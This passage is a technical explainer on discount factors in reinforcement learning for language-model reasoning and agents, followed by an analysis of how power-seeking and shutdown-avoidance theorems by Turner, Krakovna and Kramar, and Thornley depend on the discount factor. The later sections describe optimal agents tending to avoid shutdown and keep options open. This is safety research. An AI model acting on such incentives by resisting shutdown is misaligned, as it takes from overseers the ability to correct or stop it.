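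Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5.

| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
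| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

With outcome rewards, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the credit-assignment horizon is the whole attempt. If a correct attempt has 2,000 tokens and 600 of them are a false start, GRPO reinforces the false start as strongly as the step that solved the problem. In an agent run, all the tokens the model wrote get the same advantage, across every turn.

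This crude method works because errors average out over many attempts. Suppose an agent reaches a point where it looks up the documentation in half of its attempts and guesses in the other half. It succeeds in 60% of the attempts with a lookup and 40% of those with a guess. In a large group, the tokens for looking get an advantage of about +1 or −1 in any one attempt, but +0.2 on average. It takes about 25 attempts with a lookup for the noise in that average to shrink to the same size. If the success rates were 51% and 49%, it would take about 2,500.

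Long runs contain many such small choices. Zhang says agent runs typically last 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow.

### Why developers don't discount

Researchers rarely try discount factors other than γ = 1, which Yang and colleagues found in nearly all frameworks. It is the default for PPO in verl, TRL and OpenRLHF, three widely used open-source libraries.

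One reason is the number of tokens. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives after 10,000 tokens has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The table shows how close to 1 a per-token discount must be for the final reward to matter at the start of a long run.

| Tokens before the reward | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.9999 | Weight at γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
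| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 131,000 | about 10⁻⁵⁷² | 0.000002 | 0.27 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel a factor shared by the whole group, except that the code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. That constant is so large compared with a reward of 10⁻⁴⁴ that the result would stay close to zero. Even without the constant, the division would not cancel differences in reward caused by length. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens would get 2.7 times the reward of a correct answer of 10,100 tokens.

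There is also little need for a discount, since every attempt ends. With a reward of 1 for success, the expected undiscounted return is the probability of success, which developers want to raise.

GRPO in its usual form doesn't allow a discount between turns. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents, that developers apply GRPO to agents by treating the whole interaction as one action. This fixes γ at 1 and rules out separate credit for each turn.

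### How long the episodes are

With γ = 1, the horizon is the whole episode, so the limits on tokens, turns and time bound it, as a discount does when training an agent to play a video game.

A token cap usually limits reasoning in a single response. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with a cap of 32,768 tokens and later raised it to 65,536. According to Zhang, its successor R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition.

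Some developers use the length cap to train models to write shorter responses. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over the cap and lowers the cap with each round of training. Other methods subtract a penalty that grows with the length of the response.

Agent runs usually have a turn limit as well. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with limits of 50 turns per run, 2,048 tokens per turn and roughly 29,000 to 33,000 tokens per run. An agent could average only about 600 tokens per turn over 50 turns, so a run could reach its token limit well before its turn limit.

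*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent trained on runs averaging 45,000 tokens. Zhang says agent runs routinely span 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens.

Most published wall-clock times come from tests of finished agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about 13 seconds per action. At that pace, a 50-turn run would take about 11 minutes. The paper also mentions tests with time budgets of up to eight hours and others in which a run exceeds 20 million tokens. These figures don't measure the length of training episodes.

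*KLong* (2026) trains an agent on tasks too long for the usual time and context limits, and extends the timeout in stages. This lengthens the horizon during training, which OpenAI Five did by raising γ instead.

An episode can run longer than the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Yang and colleagues describe a method that periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary, then continues from that and the original prompt. If one reward at the end covers the whole run, training can also improve the summaries. If a summary omits a password the agent needs an hour later, the run fails, and the summary's tokens get a negative advantage along with all the others.

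OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as its first model trained to work across several context windows in this way. It reported that the model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but not how long its training episodes were. Like OpenAI, the other leading closed laboratories publish context lengths and test results, but generally not the discount factor, the longest training episode or the share of training spent on long runs. Outsiders therefore have to infer these models' horizons from published research and open-weight models.

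### Finer credit without a shorter horizon

As runs get longer, a single shared advantage carries less information about each action. Developers can assign credit more precisely while keeping γ = 1.

PPO does this with a value network, but its usual λ suits short episodes. At λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, an error in the value estimate 100 tokens after an action has a weight of 0.006. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) identifies this decay as one reason PPO fails on long reasoning. Its method, VC-PPO, trains the value network with λ = 1, so that the final reward directly trains every token's estimate, and keeps λ = 0.95 for the policy to reduce noise.

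A follow-up method from ByteDance, VAPO, instead adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

where l is the length in tokens. For 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.98 and the weights on later errors add up to about 50 tokens. For 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998 and they add up to about 500. The window is always about 5% of the response. Neither method changes the goal, since γ remains 1.

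ProCredit uses no value network. AppWorld decides whether an agent has succeeded by running a set of checks on the final state of the apps, and Ma and colleagues run the same checks after every turn. Progress Φ is the fraction of checks passed, and the reward for a turn is

rₜ = 0.5 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

A full success also earns 1 at the end. One of their examples is a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, which has three checks. A successful run looks like this:

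| Turn | Progress after the turn | Reward for progress | Return from this turn onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Set the alarm to 06:00 | 1/3 | 0.167 | 1.5 |
| Switch off the gym alarm | 2/3 | 0.167 | 1.333 |
| Switch off the work alarm | 1 | 0.167 | 1.167 |
| Declare the task complete | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Reading the list earns no reward, but its return equals the next turn's because all the rewards come after it. Ma and colleagues subtract the average return over all turns in the group, then add a GRPO-style advantage for the whole run. An agent that fails after fixing two alarms now gets a better training signal than one that fixes none. Among training groups in which every attempt failed, 55% contained such differences for the smallest model and 39% for the middle one. Plain GRPO would have provided no training signal from these groups.

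The table shows the percentage of AppWorld test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs per entry. All models are from the Qwen3.5 family.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

The methods in the lower two rows give each run the same total score and differ only in whether they credit individual turns, so most of the gain seems to come from crediting progress to the turn where it happened. The advantage over GRPO is smallest for the largest model, which has fewer failed attempts to learn from.

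This approach needs checks that give useful results partway through a task. If a program passes all its tests only after the last edit, every turn gets the same credit again.

GEM tests another way to credit turns separately. Liu and colleagues compute the return from each turn onwards and normalise these returns over the whole batch. This did better than GRPO on their multi-turn games with rewards along the way. GRPO performed well on single-turn problems, where there is only one turn to credit.

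### Discounting reasoning tokens

With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 500 tokens or 5,000, so models can become wordy without losing reward. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports that agents trained with GRPO on longer Sudoku tasks gradually took more turns than they needed. Setting γ below 1 would discourage the extra turns by reducing the reward for solving the task later.

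Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on mathematics. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful attempts have an average length of L, its discounted value for γ near 1 is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)]

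When γ is close enough to 1, the discounted objective ranks policies by accuracy (p) and favors brevity (lower L) only to break ties. Ayoub and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, some γ below 1 gives this ordering.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. For example, one policy might get 90% of problems right with 500 reasoning tokens, while another gets 88% right with 300.

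| γ per token | Value of the longer policy | Value of the shorter policy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 | longer |
| 0.9999 | 0.856 | 0.854 | longer |
| 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.652 | shorter |

In the experiments, discounted GRPO produced noticeably shorter responses with roughly the same accuracy. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the other tests are harder.

| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discount | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discount |
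|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Accuracy matched partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values and, among those that did at least as well as γ = 1 in training, reported the one with the shortest responses. This is a sensible way to tune γ, but it doesn't mean that every discount is harmless. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening responses and could reduce accuracy. The gain on AIME is also less impressive than it looks, because that test has only 30 problems.

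They also had to restrict the discount to the reasoning. Discounting the entire response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes saved tokens by leaving out tags that the checker needed or dropping zeros from long numbers. They also penalized the model for changing too quickly, to keep it from learning to stop before it had reasoned at all.

### Discounting turns

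In one of GEM's games, the agent must guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. At γ = 1, an agent that counts up from 1 can earn as much as one that uses binary search, if it finds the number before the turn limit. At γ = 0.9 per turn, a win on guess 6 is worth 0.59 and a win on guess 25 is worth only 0.08.

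Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on this game with several values of the discount factor γ. Smaller values led to fewer turns and pushed the agent towards binary search. They note that developers who use GRPO have to get the same effect by adjusting the maximum number of turns.

Discounting suits this game because extra guesses are wasted, but in AppWorld many turns are necessary. Ma and colleagues trained ProCredit there with γ = 0.95 per turn, an effective horizon of 20 turns, and with γ = 1. Removing the discount raised task completion from 68.5% to 71.5% for the smallest model, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the middle one and from 65.1% to 78.7% for the largest. Results at γ = 0.95 varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points for the largest model. But another method, GiGPO, also improved without the discount at the two larger sizes, by 17 points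 at the largest.

Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". If an agent inserts a turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the return of each earlier turn falls by 1−γ times the discounted value of those rewards. At γ = 0.95, that is 5% for each extra turn, whether the agent idled or carefully checked the instructions. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit over 90% of the time. When they recalculated the credit for the same runs at γ = 1, this happened in only 5% to 16% of groups.

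The agents duly took fewer turns. The table divides the tasks by how often agents trained with GRPO had solved them.

| Model and difficulty | Turns at γ = 1 | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
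| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Performance fell most on medium and hard tasks. With the discount, the 9-billion-parameter model solved half as many hard tasks, and its score on easy tasks fell by nearly 7 points. The discount applied only to the half of ProCredit's advantage that credits individual turns. The other half still used the undiscounted score, so discounting the full objective might reduce performance further.

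Ma and colleagues didn't tune γ as Ayoub and colleagues did, and they tested no values between 0.95 and 1. Their result therefore rules out a 20-turn horizon (γ = 0.95) for tasks of 20 to 30 turns, but a γ closer to 1 might have removed wasted turns without making the agent fail the hard tasks.

Another experiment offers weak evidence for discounting. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code in at most three turns. Their method, GTPO, gives each turn its own discounted return. The average score on two tests was 46.2% without discounting (γ = 1), 46.9% at γ = 0.9, 45.1% at γ = 0.7 and 45.4% at γ = 0.5.

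But the scores listed for γ = 1 are identical to those of a version that also lacked GTPO's partial credit for failed attempts. If both sets of scores come from the same run, partial credit could explain the advantage of γ = 0.9. When Ding and colleagues added the discount without partial credit, the average fell from 46.2% to 45.3%. With three turns and γ = 0.9, the first turn receives 81% of the final reward, so large effects from discounting would be surprising either way.

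### A price on length

When the only reward is for final success, the agent has no smaller early reward to take, so a discount only makes it trade its chance of success against speed, as in board games. Taking n more steps is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than γ⁻ⁿ. At γ = 0.95 per turn, ten more turns have to raise that chance by a factor of 1.67, for example from 40% to 67%. At γ = 0.9999 per token, 1,000 more tokens have to raise it by a factor of about 1.11.

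Discounting helped the mathematics models because they used more tokens than they needed and Ayoub and colleagues chose a mild discount. It hurt ProCredit's agents because they needed most of their turns and the discount was steep. A fixed penalty per step has nearly the same effect when γ is close to 1, and developers can adjust it without changing γ.

When each turn has its own score, a discount sets the ordinary trade-off between present and future rewards, as in a video game with frequent points. Baronio and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Kevin to write fast code for graphics processors and revise it based on test results. Each revision's return is its own score plus 0.4 times the next revision's score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on, which gives an effective horizon of 1.7 revisions. A slow program that leads to a fast one still earns some credit, but the model is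 also strongly rewarded for making the present version good.

### Longer tasks with the same reasoning

A model can fail to learn from a long run even when the horizon covers all of it. Longer tasks usually also require harder reasoning, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, separated the two by building tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning that differed only in how many actions they required. Increasing length alone made training severely unstable. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful runs and working out which actions mattered.

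The first problem arises, for example, when an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the run.

| Steps required | Chance of success | Chance that all eight attempts in a group fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | less than 0.001% |
| 15 | 46% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

At 100 steps, 95% of GRPO's groups would provide no learning signal, even though the agent is no worse at each step. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so their success rate usually falls less steeply as runs get longer.

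*h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of this kind, that training on full-length tasks with only a final reward requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task. In that model, starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this growth and is as efficient as rewarding every step.

Kim and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the number of decisions an agent makes. One bundles several steps into a single higher-level action, and the other divides the task into subgoals. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. If an agent that makes each decision correctly 95% of the time could replace 50 single steps with ten bundled ones at the same accuracy, its chance of success would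 rise from 8% to 60%.

The agents trained with shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks, often without further training. An agent can therefore sometimes complete tasks longer than its training episodes.

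## What the power-seeking theorems assume about discounting

Turner and colleagues proved some of their results on power-seeking for every discount factor and others only for average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. Their claim that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown rests mainly on the average-reward results. Most game-playing agents and robots are trained with γ between 0.95 and 0.9999, so it matters how quickly the tendency weakens as γ falls below 1.

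### POWER

The theorems cover finite MDPs in which each reward depends only on the state. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging a state's optimal value over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return that any policy can get from state s under R, and E is the average over R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The later rewards have weights γ, γ² and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor in front turns their weighted sum into a weighted average. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

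One of their examples has a start state with three exits. One exit leads straight to a terminal state, where the agent stays forever. The left exit leads through an entry state to two linked states. The agent can stay in one of them but must move straight back from the other. The right exit leads through an entry state to another linked pair, where the agent can stay in either state.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the terminal state, the agent collects the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand pair, it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. In the left-hand pair, let a be the reward of the state where the agent can stay, and b the reward of the other. Starting from the first state, the agent stays if a is larger and otherwise alternates, collecting b, a, b, a and so on. In both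 cases its weighted average reward is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1+γ), so the state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

| State | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left-hand state where the agent can stay | 0.611 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| Right-hand state | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The order is the same at every γ between 0 and 1. The left-hand state's POWER falls as γ rises because an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can be there only every other step.

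γ also affects which moves matter. If an agent can step between two states in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01. With a long horizon, only moves that the agent can't quickly undo make much difference to its POWER, and shutdown is the obvious example.

### What "most reward functions" means

A reward function for a finite MDP is a list with one number for each state. Turner and colleagues consider all permutations of such a list, meaning all the ways of assigning its numbers to the states. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, for every list, at least as many permutations satisfy it strictly as satisfy its reverse.

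In the example, a list with a single 1 and otherwise zeros produces a tie, which satisfies the definition. Going right is better if the 1 lands on any of three right-hand states, going left is better if it lands on any of three left-hand states, and neither is better if it lands elsewhere. A list with two 1s breaks the tie. If one lands on the left-hand state where the agent can't stay and the other on a right-hand state of the linked pair, going right is better at γ near 1, and no mirror-image placement favours going left.

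The definition weights every permutation equally, so it doesn't measure how likely an engineer is to choose any of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The full definition covers probability distributions over reward functions as well as single reward functions. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the inequality holds for that distribution itself.

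### Options that contain a copy of other options

Proposition 6.9, the result that holds at every discount factor, compares two actions at the same state and requires that the options after one contain a copy of the options after the other. In the example, each left-hand state can be paired with a right-hand one so that every route on the left has a matching route on the right that visits the paired states at the same times. On the right, the agent can also stay in either state of the pair.

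The proposition has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- Going right leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions, provided the agent can't get back to the start after going left.
- Going right is optimal at least as often, provided the agent can reach the states on both sides only by taking one of these two actions at the start, or an action with the same effect.

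Both conclusions hold for all γ from 0 to 1. The proof of the second takes any reward function that makes going left strictly better and swaps the rewards of each left-hand state and its right-hand partner. The right-hand counterpart of the best left-hand route is then worth what that route was worth before the swap, while each left-hand route is worth only what its counterpart was worth. Going right is now strictly better, so every reward function that makes going left better has its own partner that makes going right better.

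Discounting doesn't interfere with this argument because paired routes deliver their rewards at the same steps. If the right-hand states came ten steps later, the copy would no longer exist. Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy.

At γ = 0 the proposition is true but nearly uninformative, because the agent compares only the rewards of the next states. Left and right lead to one entry state each, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, the two entry states are equally likely to have the higher reward. The extra options on the right don't affect the choice, so the agent has no tendency to go there. Turner and colleagues claim a strict advantage only for γ strictly between 0 and 1, and only if the extra options include one that is uniquely optimal for some reward function.

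### More places to end up

Theorem 6.13 drops the requirement about timing, but only for agents that maximise average reward. It compares sets of patterns an agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or cycling among several. Each pattern is defined by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with any pattern outside the two sets that could be optimal, then under most reward functions an average-optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

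According to a corollary, if an agent can remain in any of at least three single states, average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any particular one. They can still pass through it, as when a robot pauses in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so a policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state and conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. In their *Pac-Man* example, one move leads to immediate death, while the others keep thousands of possible endings open.

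In that paper, Turner and colleagues proved only part of the step from average reward to a γ slightly below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1. They left the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work, and conjectured that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes further results on transferring incentives from one discount rate to another.

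Moving towards a state with more POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, the state with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3 as γ approaches 1) is a detour for most reward functions, and moving towards it is optimal only a third of the time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results predict behaviour better when agents have a chance at near-absolute power, since in many situations no notion of power ranks the available options.

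### Stopping or going on

A small example shows what happens between γ = 0 and the limit. An agent has two actions. "Stop" leads at once to a permanent state, which the agent never leaves. "Go on" leads through d intermediate states to a choice of three permanent states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

To find the probability that continuing is optimal, we multiply all returns by 1−γ, so that a reward of x at every step forever has a return of x.

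1. Stopping is worth x, the reward of its permanent state.
2. Going on is worth Z = (1−γ)(y₁ + γy₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹y_d) + γᵈM, where the y's are the intermediate rewards and M is the largest of the three permanent ones.
3. The weights in Z add up to 1, so Z lies between 0 and 1. Since x is uniform, the probability that it falls below any given Z is Z itself. The probability that going on is optimal is therefore the average of Z.
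4. Each y averages 1/2, and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. The intermediate rewards have a combined weight of 1−γᵈ, which gives

P(go on) = (1−γᵈ)/2 + 3γᵈ/4 = 0.5 + 0.25γᵈ

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

As γ approaches 1, the probability approaches 0.75, because three of the four permanent states lie beyond "go on" and the best of the four is among them three times out of four. The average-reward theorem covers this case. If d = 0, all four permanent states are one step away, so the options match in timing, as Proposition 6.9 requires, and the probability is 0.75 at every γ. With intermediate states, the tendency to go on shrinks in proportion to γᵈ.

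Adding more permanent states doesn't make up for their distance. With n permanent states instead of three, the probability is 0.5 + γᵈ(n/(n+1) − 0.5), which is always below 0.5 + 0.5γᵈ. At γ = 0.99 and d = 1,000, going from three permanent states to a million raises the probability from 0.50001 to 0.50002.

The figures assume that intermediate states give as much reward, on average, as stopping does. If they give none, going on is worth γᵈM and is optimal with probability 0.75γᵈ. At γ = 0.99 and d = 100 that probability is 0.27, so stopping is optimal for most reward functions. A short horizon can therefore reverse the tendency as well as weaken it. However, if a reward function gives reward only in one of the far permanent states, going on is optimal at any γ above 0. The probabilities describe a population of reward functions and can be a poor guide to any one of them.

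### How close to 1 is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, use "Blackwell discount factor" for the γ above which the optimal policies of a finite MDP stop changing. For any γ above it, every policy that is optimal with discounting also maximises average reward.

Their proof that it exists starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many discount factors. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so there are finitely many discount factors at which any two of them cross. Between the last crossing below 1 and γ = 1, their ranking can't change.

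Before that point, the ranking can change repeatedly. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among three actions:

| Action | Rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

A is best up to γ = 1/4, B is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is best again above 1/2, except that C ties with A at 3/4. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that, with just two actions, the optimal choice can switch back and forth any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

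The threshold depends on the rewards. In the earlier choice between stopping and going on, with d = 100, suppose each intermediate state gives a reward of 0.5, the stop state 0.8 and the best far state 0.9. Going on is better when 0.5(1−γ¹⁰⁰) + 0.9γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 0.8, which happens above γ ≈ 0.9971, an effective horizon of about 350 steps. If the best far state gives 0.81 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.9997, or 3,050 steps. As the gap between the two permanent rewards shrinks to zero, the threshold approaches 1. So no single γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function, although a higher γ is enough for more of them. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a tight bound on the threshold for maximising average reward. The bound reflects the same trade-off between how close a policy comes to the best average reward and how much it can gain along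 the way.

Random transitions can push the threshold much closer to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of n states to show this. At the start, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or try to move along the chain for a reward of −1. Each move succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If it reaches the last state, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

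With ten states and M = 10, the agent needs nine successes in a row, and it is penalised for about a billion attempts on average before it gets them. Trying is worthwhile only if earning 1 per step forever outweighs those penalties, so 1/(1−γ) has to be roughly a billion. At γ = 0.9999, the optimal policy is to wait at the start. An agent maximising average reward would keep trying.

The researchers built this as a worst case, and ordinary environments may have far lower thresholds. Allamigeon and colleagues also prove that an effective horizon of about two trillion steps is enough for any ten-state environment with rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and probabilities in multiples of 0.1. Such bounds guarantee that a threshold exists, but they are too loose to show whether γ = 0.999 is high enough for a particular task.

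### Agents that needn't be optimal

Real agents are seldom optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition applies to any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a fixed permutation of the parameters turns every case in which it favours A into one in which it favours B. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same parameter setting twice, then among the permutations of any parameter setting, at least n times as many lead the procedure to favour B as to favour A.

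In their version of *Pac-Man*, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, so that death is best. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. For each utility function that favours death, there are two that favour survival.

The same counting applies to an agent that picks an ending at random or follows an arbitrary numerical setting. It doesn't apply to an agent that always chooses death, because changing its parameters doesn't change its choice.

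The theorem contains no discount factor. In the *Pac-Man* example, utility depends only on how the game ends, which the paper equates with maximising average reward. For a discounting agent, the horizon affects whether swapping a near reward with a distant one changes the decision. In the earlier choice, with d = 100, intermediate rewards of 0.5, a reward of 0.9 for stopping and 0.8 in the best far state, the agent stops. If the 0.9 and 0.8 are swapped, an agent with γ = 0.9999 goes on, because going on is worth about 0.896 and stopping is worth 0.8. At γ = 0.99, going on is worth only about 0.65, so the agent still stops.

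A myopic procedure can also be retargetable if the larger set is immediately available. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that starts the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by taking whichever of five actions has the highest immediate reward. For every reward function that favours moving down, four permutations favour a different action, because there are four other actions. This involves no preference for staying alive. Retargetability implies that an agent avoids shutdown to keep distant options open only if its decisions respond to rewards that far in the future.

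### Trained agents that face shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this theorem to an agent after training. They assume the agent has learned a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that all such reward functions are equally likely. There are usually many of them. For example, if a game's coin always lay at the end of the level during training, the agent may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end.

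The agent then enters a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down, while the others keep it running and let it reach states it can revisit indefinitely. Rewards are never negative, and the reward for the shutdown state counts only once.

Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a revisitable state, and suppose V is greater than 1. If shutting down is optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the revisitable state. Swapping the two rewards would let the agent collect the higher one V times by staying on, or the lower one once by shutting down, so shutting down would no longer be optimal. If n revisitable states have V above 1, at least n out of every n+1 reward functions that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

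Whether V exceeds 1 depends on the discount factor. If the agent passes through d intermediate states and can then stay in the revisitable state, V = γᵈ/(1−γ).

| Intermediate states, d | V at γ = 0.99 | γ needed for V > 1 | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | about 0.84 | 6 steps |
| 100 | 37 | about 0.967 | 30 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | about 0.995 | 190 steps |

These horizons are much shorter than the distances. With three revisitable states, d = 100 and γ = 0.99, at least three-quarters of the reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, compared with 59% in the earlier example with the same γ and d. The main reason for the difference is that the stop state in that example gives reward at every step forever, as a terminal state does in the model of Turner and colleagues, whereas shutdown here gives reward only once. The farsightedness required for the argument therefore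 depends heavily on how the model assigns reward after shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, including a high discount factor, a randomly chosen goal and a complete break from the training states. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects mainly to the random choice of goal, because agents generalise from the situations they have met.

### Patience and the shutdown button

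*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences and does not require it to maximise discounted reward. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The first theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it prefers better odds of a better outcome, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and tries to get it pressed if it prefers the other outcome.

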